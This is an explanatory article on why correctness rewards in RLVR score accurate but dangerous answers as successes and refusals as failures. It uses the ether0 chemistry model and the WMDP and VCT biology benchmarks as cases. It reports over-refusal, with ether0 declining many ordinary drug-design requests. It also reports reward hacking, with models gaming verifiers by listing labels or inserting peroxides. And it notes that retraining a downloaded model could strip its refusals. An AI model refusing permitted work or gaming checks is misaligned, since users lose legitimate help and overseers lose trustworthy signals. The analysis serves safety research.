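# Correctness rewards and hazardous requests: why accurate but dangerous answers score as successes

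## How a correctness reward scores an answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program scores each one by comparing it with an answer key or running it against a test. The training algorithm then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. Developers first used RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming and have since extended it to chemistry, biology and computer security, where accurate answers are sometimes dangerous. Because the program checks only accuracy, it gives full marks to correct instructions for making a poison and no marks to a refusal.

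A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. In the older form of this method, the reward comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. If those people marked down dangerous answers, the reward model can learn to score such answers lower, though it can also learn to repeat people's mistakes.

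RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program (or sometimes another language model) that checks the answer. A correctness reward is a score that depends only on the verifier's verdict. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly published models, introduced the term RLVR and used a simple form of it that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, over roughly 30,000 prompts. About half of those were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could check.

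*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, sorts verifiers into three families. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it equals the one in the key. The rule-based grader in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is an answer checker. It reads the answer from a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary and compares the result with the known solution. Execution-based checkers run the answer, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an answer against a reference.

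### The objective

The quantity that RLVR training tries to make as large as possible, in the form that *Tulu 3* gives it, is:

E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model π writes to it, and v(x, y) is the verifier's score. E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. In the second term, π₀ is the model at the start of this stage of training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from those of π₀. The objective is expected correctness minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model.

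When the verifier scores each answer 1 or 0, the first term is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A model whose answers pass 30 times in 100 has an expected reward of 0.3.

Neither term measures harm. The drift penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, so if the model used to refuse dangerous requests, the penalty discourages it from losing that habit. But the penalty preserves good and bad habits alike, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations omit it by setting β to zero. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, the model drifted further with a lower β, and more drift typically went with lower average scores across the whole set of evaluations, even where the score on the trained task rose. Abilities that the reward doesn't measure can therefore get worse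 while the reward rises.

### Five outcomes and two scores

An answer can be correct or incorrect and harmful or harmless, which gives four combinations, and refusal is a fifth outcome. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests a judge model meant for safety training, gives usable definitions of harm and refusal. The judge answers a separate yes/no question about each. Content is harmful if it "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society", regardless of any safety claims in the response. A refusal declines the request in whole or in substance, including by deflecting, lecturing, or answering only a sanitized version of the question.

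| Outcome | Example | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and harmless | The right answer to a school chemistry problem | 1 |
| Correct and harmful | Accurate instructions for making a toxic agent | 1 |
| Incorrect and harmless | A slip in the arithmetic of the same school problem | 0 |
| Incorrect and harmful | Instructions with an error that still take a reader most of the way | 0 |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | 0 |

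The reward distinguishes only between the first two rows and the last three. It is harm-blind, meaning that equally correct answers get the same score whatever harm each could do. The fourth row gets a zero only because the instructions contain a mistake. If the model corrected the mistake, its answer would belong in the second row and get the point.

A refusal gets the lowest score, along with wrong answers, because it contains no final answer for the answer checker to grade. The score is the same whether the model had good reason to decline, declined a question it could have answered safely (over-refusal), or did not know the answer.

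This lowers the reward for a cautious model. If ten of 100 training questions have dangerous answers, a model that refuses those ten and gets everything else right has an expected reward of 0.90. A model can reach 1.00 only by answering the dangerous ten correctly too. This hardly matters in mathematics, where very few correct answers are dangerous and the second row of the table is close to empty. Many more answers fall in that row when the training questions come from fields where the correct answer is itself the hazard.

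Ordinary factual questions provide some evidence that models respond to the low value of a non-answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the questions for which a model gave no extractable answer. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unattempted, while DeepSeek-R1, which its developers built from the same base model with reinforcement learning, left 81. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the count fell from 2,492 to 63 after reinforcement learning. The correctness reward cannot explain all of that second drop, because a version of the same Qwen model that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning left just 76. Saying "I don't know" to a factual question also differs from declining a dangerous one, so these figures make a loss of refusals plausible but do not establish it.

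### A worked group of four answers

The objective defines the goal of training, and a separate algorithm determines how each answer changes the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that uses less memory. PPO trains an additional network to estimate how well the model is expected to do, then compares each answer's result with that estimate. GRPO drops this network and instead samples a group of answers to the same question, comparing each one with the rest of the group.

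The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G) ) / std(r₁ … r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage means that the update makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means that it makes the answer less likely.

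Suppose the question is a hazardous one and the model writes four answers. One is correct, one is wrong, and two are refusals. The verifier gives 1 to the correct answer and 0 to each of the others, so the mean is 0.25. For the standard deviation, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, square each reward's distance from the mean, average the four squares, and take the root. The squares are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, their average is 0.1875, and the root is 0.433. The advantages follow:

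| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (and dangerous) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update pushes the model towards the dangerous answer and away from the refusals and the wrong answer, giving each refusal the same weight as the wrong answer. Every number in the table would be the same if the question were about table salt.

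Variants of the algorithm change the size of the advantages but not their order. Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi mention, skips the division by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be the figures in the third column, +0.75 and −0.25, and the refusals would still get the same advantage as the wrong answer.

If all four answers are refusals, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, which is why practical versions of the formula add a tiny constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then 0, so the group contributes no reward signal. The same is true of three refusals and a wrong answer, or of four correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method, DAPO, that discards such groups. So if a model always refuses a certain question, the reward neither encourages nor discourages refusing it, because no answer in the group has a different score.

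That protection depends on how consistently the model refuses. If a model refuses a question 95 times in 100 and answers it correctly the other five, a group of four contains at least one correct answer about 19 percent of the time, and a group of 16 about 56 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than related methods use, because the advantage depends on the comparison within the group.

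The textbook also notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the answers in a group are correct or nearly all are incorrect, because the standard deviation is then small. One correct answer among 15 refusals has an advantage of +3.87, more than twice the +1.73 it had in a group of four, while each refusal gets −0.26. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to a mostly cautious model's single lapse. How far one update moves the model also depends on other settings, including a clipping rule that limits the change in each step. But training repeats the step many times, and each success makes another more likely to be sampled.

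### Harm-blindness, verifier error and reward hacking

Most research on what goes wrong in RLVR deals with two other problems, and it is easy to run them together with this one.

A verifier can err by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or accepting an incorrect one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. False positives also occur when language models are used as judges, and some will approve a response that contains only a colon.

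Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit such a weakness. Moya and colleagues define a hack as an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts. They cite an example from inductive reasoning, where the task is to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example, and these answers passed because the verifier checked only the labels. As hacks become more common, the reward can rise while real performance falls.

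A harm-blind reward can score a dangerous answer as a success without any failure of this kind. In the worked group, the key is right, the verifier grades the answer correctly, and the model has solved the problem it was set. A perfect verifier, one that accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one, would by definition eliminate verifier error and hacks in Moya and colleagues' sense, but the dangerous answer would still get +1.73.

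*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) names only one way for RLVR to fail, in which the model finds "solutions that pass verification but are not genuinely correct". This is adequate if the developer wants only correctness. A correct recipe for something lethal passes verification and is genuinely correct, so it is not a failure by this definition. Gupta and Joshi list many more problems, including false positives and false negatives at several points in the training loop, but most of their evidence also uses correctness of the final answer as the standard. They warn about false positives when they observe that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", but the observation applies equally to true positives that are dangerous.

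One could reasonably treat harm-blindness as a form of reward hacking rather than a separate problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that diverges from the intended objective because training optimizes a stand-in for it. If the developers intended their model to be safe as well as correct, the dangerous answer fits that description. Gupta and Joshi leave room for the same reading. They measure a verifier's errors against the reward the designer intends, and they acknowledge that equating this reward with final-answer correctness is a choice. If the intended reward also required safety, a correct but dangerous answer that the verifier accepted would be a false positive.

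The objection is right about the wording, but the two problems need different repairs. Gupta and Joshi separate verifier error from specification error, where the criterion itself is wrong, and note that a better judge fixes only verifier error. Harm-blindness belongs with specification error. Even if a developer doubles the number of tests or corrects every entry in the answer key, the dangerous answer will still score 1 until training accounts for something other than correctness.

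### Whether the reward has to measure harm

A correctness reward does not have to measure whether an answer is dangerous. No single reward measures everything a developer cares about, and other parts of training can teach the model what to refuse.

Developers do work this way. The *Tulu 3* models went through preference tuning, which trains on choices between answers, before RLVR began. DeepSeek-R1's developers added the safety signal later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a reinforcement-learning stage with only rule-based rewards, followed by one that added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers of the chemistry model ether0 likewise added refusals after the correctness training. Keeping the signals apart may also have a practical benefit. When the *Tulu 3* team added a reward model's scores to the verifier's on school mathematics,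 the results were worse than with the verifier alone, apparently because the scores added noise. But that test used a general preference model on a harmless task, so it is weak evidence about using a safety judge on a hazardous one.

A developer can also build the missing judgment into the reward. Tu and colleagues note that RLVR rewards often have several components, one of which can reward well-judged refusal. *RLVP* (2026) similarly added a penalty for destructive actions to the task-completion reward of a model that issues commands. Destructive actions fell to a sixth of their level under outcome-only training, and the model issued more productive commands than before, so the drop did not come from doing less. The method requires a concrete action that a program can detect, and a destructive command is easier to detect than a dangerous paragraph of chemistry.

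In every version of the reply, the knowledge of what is dangerous comes from outside the correctness reward. A result that Moya and colleagues prove about hacks helps explain why. They show that the training record of prompts, answers and verdicts can be identical whether some accepted answers are hacks or none are, so no monitor that relies on the record alone can distinguish the two cases. Their proof concerns correctness, but the reasoning also applies to harm, because the rewards and updates stay the same however the accepted answers are labeled as dangerous or safe. A chemist could pick out the dangerous answers in the record, but only by using knowledge that the verifier never supplied.

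So the reply is right in principle but has practical weaknesses. If safety training comes first, its effects have to last through a stage in which refusing a hazardous question always scores zero. If it comes afterwards, it has to change a model that has already practised answering such questions. If the two run together, someone has to decide how much a refusal is worth relative to a correct answer, and on which questions.

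## How the chemistry model ether0 was rewarded and then taught to refuse

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that they had turned a drug-design program into a generator of poisons. The program proposed new molecules and scored them as possible medicines, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. The team changed that penalty to a bonus. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, recounts that the program then produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. They included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

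The team meant this as a warning. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a 2022 article, reports that the work followed an invitation to speak at a 2021 conference, and that such invitations often lead speakers to consider how others could misuse their research. The team withheld operational details. Nobody synthesized the molecules, so their toxicity remains a prediction. The review argues that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such a generator, and that the hazard does not depend on how toxic these particular molecules are.

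The program was easy to redirect because its score had a separate term for toxicity, which normally steered it away from poisons. FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, gave its chemistry model ether0 a reward with no such term. This meant there was no toxicity penalty to reverse, but also that nothing in the reward discouraged dangerous molecules.

### The problems and the reward

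FutureHouse released ether0 in June 2025, with weights that anyone can download. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe how they trained it. They started from a general-purpose language model with 24 billion parameters, made by the company Mistral, and gave it 640,730 chemistry problems in 18 tasks and 375 subtasks. The answer to each problem is a molecule or a reaction, which the model writes in SMILES, a notation that represents a chemical structure as a line of text. These are some of the tasks:

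| Task | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility edit | 115,977 | The altered molecule has the requested predicted solubility and meets the other constraints |
| Functional group | 74,562 | The molecule has the requested formula and groups of atoms |
| Retrosynthesis | 67,252 | Ingredients are on sale and should produce the target |
| Reaction prediction | 61,205 | The product matches the recorded one |
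| Safety | 5,687 | The chosen option matches the key |
| Lethal dose | 342 | The chosen option matches the key |

For most of the training, the reward for an answer y was:

r(y) = format(y) × accuracy(y)

The format score is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is 1 if the answer meets the problem's requirements, and 0 otherwise. In one early stage, a molecule with the right formula that missed the other requirements got half a point, but the final stage of reinforcement learning dropped this partial credit.

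A refusal also scores zero under this reward. A refusal written in ordinary prose fails the format test, and one placed between the answer markers would fail the accuracy test because it is not a molecule.

Narayanan and colleagues first trained the Mistral model to imitate 14,021 examples of reasoning generated with DeepSeek-R1 and then shortened. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question, to train seven specialist models on different groups of tasks. They then trained a single general model on the specialists' correct answers and ran GRPO on it across all the tasks for 434 steps, using groups of four answers.

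Up to 90 percent of the groups in a batch gave no reward signal, because all their answers scored the same. Narayanan and colleagues therefore kept a store of problems that had recently produced mixed results, and in the last stage they drew a quarter of each batch from it. This is useful for chemistry problems that the model has only begun to solve. But if a model nearly always refused a dangerous question, its first correct answer would put the question in the store, and the model would then see it more often.

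Rare successes mattered in this project. *ether0*, the release announcement (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), mentions a task on which accuracy stayed at zero for the first 100 steps. The model then got a few answers right by chance and began to improve.

The objective included a drift penalty with a weight of 0.005, but in the last stage it initially measured drift from the newly merged chemistry model, not the original Mistral model. After 256 steps, the developers replaced that reference model with the current version of ether0. Narayanan and colleagues report that, by the end, the intensive reinforcement learning had removed the Mistral model's general ability to follow instructions and chat. They don't report whether it also removed the model's tendency to refuse, but the loss of chat ability makes this more plausible, because the reward measured neither conversation nor refusal.

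### A route to any target

Retrosynthesis is the task where a correct answer could most directly help someone make a dangerous substance. It means working backwards from a desired molecule to the ingredients that would produce it. ether0 had to propose a single reaction, and the verifier then made two checks.

First, the grader looked up the proposed ingredients in a large collection of molecules from manufacturers' catalogues. The developers stored this collection in a Bloom filter, a compact way of testing whether an item belongs to a list. Second, the grader passed the ingredients to the Molecular Transformer, an older neural network that predicts a reaction's product. If the ingredients were all on sale and the predicted product matched the target, the answer got the point.

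Neither check depends on what the target molecule does. The target is only a structure that the predicted product must match, so a painkiller and a nerve agent would go through the same procedure. Requiring ingredients that are on sale keeps the model from proposing routes that no laboratory could follow, but with a dangerous target it would also favour the routes that are easiest to carry out.

Narayanan and colleagues built ether0's target molecules by combining fragments from a commercial catalogue on paper, using standard reactions. Most of the targets were therefore probably ordinary molecules of the kind that drug chemists handle, and training on them does not mean that ether0 practised making weapons. The general filters they describe for the dataset removed molecules that were very small, very large or low in carbon, but did not screen for hazard. The paper gives no count of dangerous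 targets.

The verifier could also be wrong about the chemistry. On FutureHouse's test of reaction prediction, the Molecular Transformer got 64.1 percent of the products right, while ether0 reached 70 percent. The verifier therefore gave points to some routes that would fail in a laboratory and withheld them from some that would work. A better reaction predictor would reduce these errors for safe and dangerous targets alike.

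### Toxicity as the right answer

Two of the multiple-choice tasks deal directly with danger. One, called Safety, covers hazard classes under the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme behind the warning symbols on chemical containers. The other covers LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Together they make up just under 1 percent of the problems.

Each question lists several molecules, and the model has to pick the one that fits a description according to experimental data. The developers chose wrong options with similar structures or properties so that the model could not succeed by spotting the odd one out. The verifier compares the model's choice with the answer key, so when a question asks which molecule carries a certain hazard label, the model earns the point by picking the hazardous molecule.

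Urbina and colleagues' original generator penalized toxicity, while ether0 was rewarded for identifying it correctly. This is worth teaching because chemists need to know which compounds are corrosive or poisonous to handle them safely or leave them out of medicines, and a model that confused them would itself be hazardous. But the same knowledge also helps someone looking for the most poisonous compound.

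FutureHouse also used hazard labels to help judge whether a proposed molecule was plausible. The developers compared the molecule's parts with those of molecules that chemists had already made. For molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database, they accepted a hazard classification as evidence that somebody had made the compound. They used the labels in this check and as answer keys, but not as a penalty in the reward.

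Copying the old toxicity penalty into ether0's reward would not have worked. In the Safety questions, it would have penalized the model for correctly identifying a toxic compound. In retrosynthesis, it could have missed the danger, because the answer lists ingredients that might each be fairly harmless, while the dangerous target appears in the question. A useful harm term would have to consider the task and what the user was asking for.

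### Peroxides, hydrazines and nitro groups

The developers did have to change the reward to discourage some answers, but for a different reason. In several tasks, the model can propose any molecule that meets a set of conditions, and many molecules may qualify. A program can easily count atoms and check groups, but it can't as easily tell whether a chemist could make the molecule.

Narayanan and colleagues tried checking the model's molecules with hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard measure of drug-likeness, but the model got around them. When a formula called for a certain number of oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxides, which contain two oxygens bonded to each other. When the task was to make a molecule more soluble, it added hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogens. The developers settled on a stricter check that breaks the proposed molecule into its rings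 and small clusters of atoms. An answer fails if any of these pieces is missing from their collection of pieces from known molecules.

Even with this check, nitro groups appeared more often than the developers wanted. Unlike the earlier answers, these met every condition and contained nothing implausible, so the excess was a specification error. Narayanan and colleagues call nitro groups "reasonable and common in chemistry".

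ether0's developers listed molecular features to avoid: peroxides, hydrazines, nitro groups, charged amines, multiple thiol bonds and saturated chains of seven or more carbons. For four of the tasks, they rejected answers with any of these features when collecting the specialist models' correct answers to train the general model. They also wanted to filter a fifth task, completing a partial molecule, but too few answers would have remained.

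In the last 50 steps of the final stage, they added a bonus. A correct answer with none of the listed features got an extra point, while a correct answer with one of them kept its ordinary point. Suppose that a group contains one answer of each kind, one wrong answer and one refusal. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
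|---|---|---|
| Correct, no listed feature | 2 | +1.51 |
| Correct, with a nitro group | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.90 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.90 |

The bonus shows that FutureHouse could use a short list and a simple program to rank correct answers by a second criterion. The stated reason for the list was that these features are undesirable in a drug-like compound, not that they are dangerous. Some peroxides and nitro compounds are explosive, so a safety team might have listed them too, but it would have had little reason to list long saturated carbon chains, the main ingredient of candle wax.

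The reward could have included a list of hazardous features in the same way. The model could then have learned to prefer safe solutions on tasks that have both safe and dangerous ones, but this would not have helped where every correct answer is dangerous, as with a route to a chemical weapon. Only correct answers qualified for the bonus, so a refusal would still have received the lowest reward. The bonus also did not apply to retrosynthesis.

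### Refusals added at the end

FutureHouse used a separate training stage to teach *ether0* to refuse dangerous requests. According to the model card, the summary that accompanies the weights, these included requests about compounds on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and common malicious requests, such as how to make explosives or poisons. A later copy of the card from FutureHouse states that this safety training came last, after the GRPO stage across all tasks.

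The schedules are lists of chemicals that governments agreed on under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and Schedule 2 covers those with limited ones. The card does not mention Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Using a treaty list gave FutureHouse a clear and defensible boundary that it did not have to invent. But ether0 is good at designing new molecules, and a new toxic molecule may not match any listed compound or family.

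FutureHouse also argued that the remaining risk was low. In the announcement, Narayanan and colleagues say that the model has "little to no utility" for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that chemists learn at the bench, such as setting up reaction conditions and workups (the steps that isolate a product after the reaction). In the model card, FutureHouse acknowledges that ether0 "can modulate toxicity" because it has learned how the body processes drugs, but says that the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds are generally known.

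This argument is reasonable for well-known poisons. Someone who wants to make one can already look up its structure, and the harder part is the laboratory work, which ether0 was never trained to do. The argument is weaker for retrosynthesis, the task of choosing ingredients to make a target molecule. This takes more than knowing the target's structure, but it isn't tacit skill, and the developers gave the model more than 67,000 problems of this kind. The point about known structures also doesn't cover new molecules, some of which Urbina and colleagues' generator produced.

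There is little public evidence on how well the refusals hold. The announcement says that FutureHouse red-teamed the model, with testers trying to get dangerous output from it, and refers readers to the manuscript for the results. The preprint has no section on red-teaming or refusal training. Its benchmark scores also don't show how much the refusals hurt performance, because they were measured before the safety training, as FutureHouse notes in an edit to the model card.

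The developers also released the reward functions. FutureHouse can monitor and filter requests on its own platform, but someone who downloads ether0 could resume the correctness training, in which refusals receive no reward.

### The refusals that MolRGen counted

Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2026), in *MOLRGEN*, came across a drawback of the refusals while testing how well language models design molecules from scratch. A typical prompt in their benchmark specifies a pocket on a protein, where a drug might bind, and often adds other goals, such as making the molecule easy to synthesize. A program scores each proposed molecule by simulating how well it fits the pocket and calculating its other properties. The team tested 13 openly available models, including ether0.

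ether0 refused at least once on 983 of the 1,000 prompts, citing concerns about harmful or prohibited substances. It refused about 11 percent of all its attempts to generate a molecule. On a second set of questions, which asked for a property of a given molecule, about 40 percent of its responses were refusals. Formont and colleagues read through cases and judged the refusals "largely unwarranted", since many of the prompts set standard goals in drug design.

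The figure of 983 is consistent with the 11 percent, although it sounds much worse. The benchmark takes many answers to each prompt, up to 48 in the main results. If each answer had an independent 11 percent chance of being a refusal, 48 answers would include at least one refusal 99.6 percent of the time, but a user who asked once would usually get a molecule.

The figure does show that nearly every prompt had at least one refusal, even though ether0 answered most of the time. If the model had consistently refused the 11 percent of prompts that looked most dangerous and answered the rest, only about 110 prompts would have had a refusal. The pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones. Whether ether0 refused a given request seems to have depended a good deal on chance.

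Refusals probably lowered ether0's benchmark score only slightly. Its best molecule out of 48 attempts scored 0.62 on average, against 0.70 for the leading models. About five of the 48 attempts were refusals. Going from 32 to 48 attempts raised its score by only 0.03, so five more molecules could not have closed the gap. Refusals matter more to someone who wants one answer, and more still in property prediction, where they made up two in five responses.

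The 40 percent figure calls for some caution because Formont and colleagues tested ether0 outside its intended use. They wanted a number or a class label, but ether0's training problems all had a molecule or a reaction as the answer, and FutureHouse tells users to ask only questions that a molecule can answer. Some of their questions also concerned acute toxicity, mutations and liver damage, which drug developers predict so that they can avoid them. A model with crude refusal training might easily misclassify such a question as an attempt to find a poison.

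Formont and colleagues did not test dangerous requests, so their counts don't show whether ether0 refuses when it should. They say safety constraints in such models are necessary and desirable, and they restrict access to their dataset to users who agree not to misuse it. But their verifier does not measure harm either. It scores generated molecules on fit to a protein and on properties such as weight and drug-likeness, but not toxicity, and it gives a response without a molecule zero. The team used this verifier to train another Mistral model with GRPO. Training ether0 the same way would discourage its refusals, including any justified ones.

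### Whether the order of training was to blame

The ether0 case is consistent with the idea that refusal works badly when developers add it last, but it can't establish this because nobody has compared the same refusal training at different points in the process. Formont and colleagues also didn't test the version of ether0 from before the safety stage, which would have shown how many of the refusals that stage introduced.

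Other explanations are at least as likely. The refusal examples may have included too few harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones for the model to learn the difference. The earlier reinforcement learning had also removed much of the model's general ability to follow instructions, so it may no longer have been able to tell a request to predict toxicity from a request for a poison. In that case, the order of training would matter indirectly, because the correctness training damaged an ability that the later refusal training needed.

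*SafeMol* (2026) offers some evidence that late refusal training need not be as indiscriminate as ether0's appears to have been. It added a stage of safety training to models that handle both text and molecular structures. The training data and tests covered refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal and ordinary chemical skill. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded far less often than on the original. The model also refused few of the legitimate requests about hazardous molecules and kept most of its performance on molecular tasks. Because *SafeMol* used different models and a different method, it can't show what went wrong with ether0.

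### Safety and the chemistry rewards of 2026

A more direct remedy would be to include safety in the reward from the start. *LatentChem* (2026) uses a chemistry reward with no safety score. It gives 1 point for putting the answer between the right markers, 0.5 points if the answer is of the right type, such as a valid molecule, and 2 points if it is correct, so a correct answer earns 3.5 points in total.

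In ether0's reward, a refusal and a wrong molecule both get zero. *LatentChem* adds scores together, which makes a refusal worth less than a valid but wrong molecule. The wrong molecule gets 1.5 points, while a refusal gets 1 point if the model puts it between the answer markers and zero if it doesn't. The developers also set the drift penalty to zero, which removed the only term that might have preserved an earlier habit of refusing.

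*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes similar designs in other models. One chemistry model uses a three-layer reward that checks the logic of the reasoning, the correctness and format of the output, and the accuracy of the chemistry. This can reject a much wider range of bad answers than comparing answers with a key, but all three layers concern whether the answer is good chemistry.

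Other researchers have put safeguards outside the reward. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 molecule generator that uses reinforcement learning, applies mandatory filters for predicted heart toxicity, mutations and lethal dose. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, also from 2026, intervenes earlier, in the training data for chemical models. In *MolSafeEval*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks for molecule generators largely overlook toxic and reactive products, and they provide a benchmark that detects them.

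These are only a few systems, and another developer may well have built a chemistry reward with a safety term. A program can compute such a term, as Urbina and colleagues' generator did in 2022 when it penalized predicted toxicity. Writing one for a language model like ether0 is harder because what makes an answer dangerous differs from task to task.

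## Biology questions whose right answer may itself be hazardous

A program can check many of ether0's molecules by calculation, but it cannot calculate why a virologist's cell culture died. Scoring an answer to that kind of question requires a key written by experts. Two well-known sets of biology questions have such keys and cover knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Their developers wanted to measure this knowledge, but the same keys could also be used to teach it.

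### Two tests of risky knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attack might proceed, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. One version has 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology, and the conference version has 3,668.

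Publishing weapons questions could help an attacker, so the team asked about precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and the team checked the whole set against US export controls.

Each question has four options, and the option the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Li and colleagues compare the scores with the 25 percent expected from guessing and with GPT-4's performance as an upper bound.

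The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers troubleshooting in the laboratory. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores, each question describes an experiment, and the task is to identify what went wrong or what to do next. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. SecureBio included methods that could be used for both legitimate and harmful ends but excluded overtly hazardous material. According to an Anthropic document that TakeOverBench quotes, major AI laboratories share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

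The test had 322 questions in April 2026. A July revision has 279, of which 107 need no image. Each question lists several statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scoring formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracket is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, which is how a correctness reward would score each question.

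Several models now score far above human experts:

| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 107 without images | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 107 without images | 50.5% |
| Beam | 107 without images | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 without images | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | All 322 | 52.0% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from SecureBio, which tested the model in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. The figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the questions differ. Reflection AI, which makes Beam, used four SecureBio tests, not WMDP, to measure biological knowledge.

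### Three ways to read an accuracy score

On most science tests, a higher score is better. One test of reward models uses items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by definition treats the correct answer as the better one. A virologist choosing an assistant could reasonably assume that a higher score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is better too.

Developers also treat high VCT scores as evidence of risk. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes the test among its evaluations of chemical and biological danger, where a high score is a reason to consider stronger safeguards. Reflection AI treats a high score as a sign of both performance and risk when it places Beam among the "highest-performing models on the risk-relevant virology knowledge" that the test measures.

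If a developer has tried to remove the knowledge, a high score means that the attempt failed. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test such attempts, which they call unlearning. Their method changed a model's internal activity on hazardous text to resemble that of a model told it was a novice. A second part of the training kept its activity on ordinary text close to the original. They judged the results with WMDP and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge:

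| Model | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 69.0% |

MMLU has its own virology questions, and Zephyr's accuracy on these fell sharply. Li and colleagues count that drop as damage, although in the same experiment they treat virology knowledge as a hazard on the other test. Whether a correct answer is good or bad depends on what the developer wants from the model, and the answer key doesn't record that.

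A low score is ambiguous too, because Reflection AI did not count refusals separately on the VCT. A model that declined a question got the same zero as one that answered it wrongly. On a related SecureBio test about especially dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions, which kept its raw accuracy below 10 percent. On the few it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7 percent on the whole test.

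SecureBio's separate refusal test, BioTIER, contains 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. The score depends only on whether the model refuses, not on whether its answer is accurate. GLM-5.2 and Beam had similar virology scores on the VCT, with GLM-5.2 ahead by 4.4 points, but Beam refused 64.6 percent of the high-risk requests in BioTIER, while GLM-5.2 refused at most 35.9 percent.

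### Using the questions as a reward

Suppose a developer trained a model on the VCT without changing its scoring. As in ether0's training, a refusal would score zero, and GRPO would make refusals less likely whenever another answer in the group was correct.

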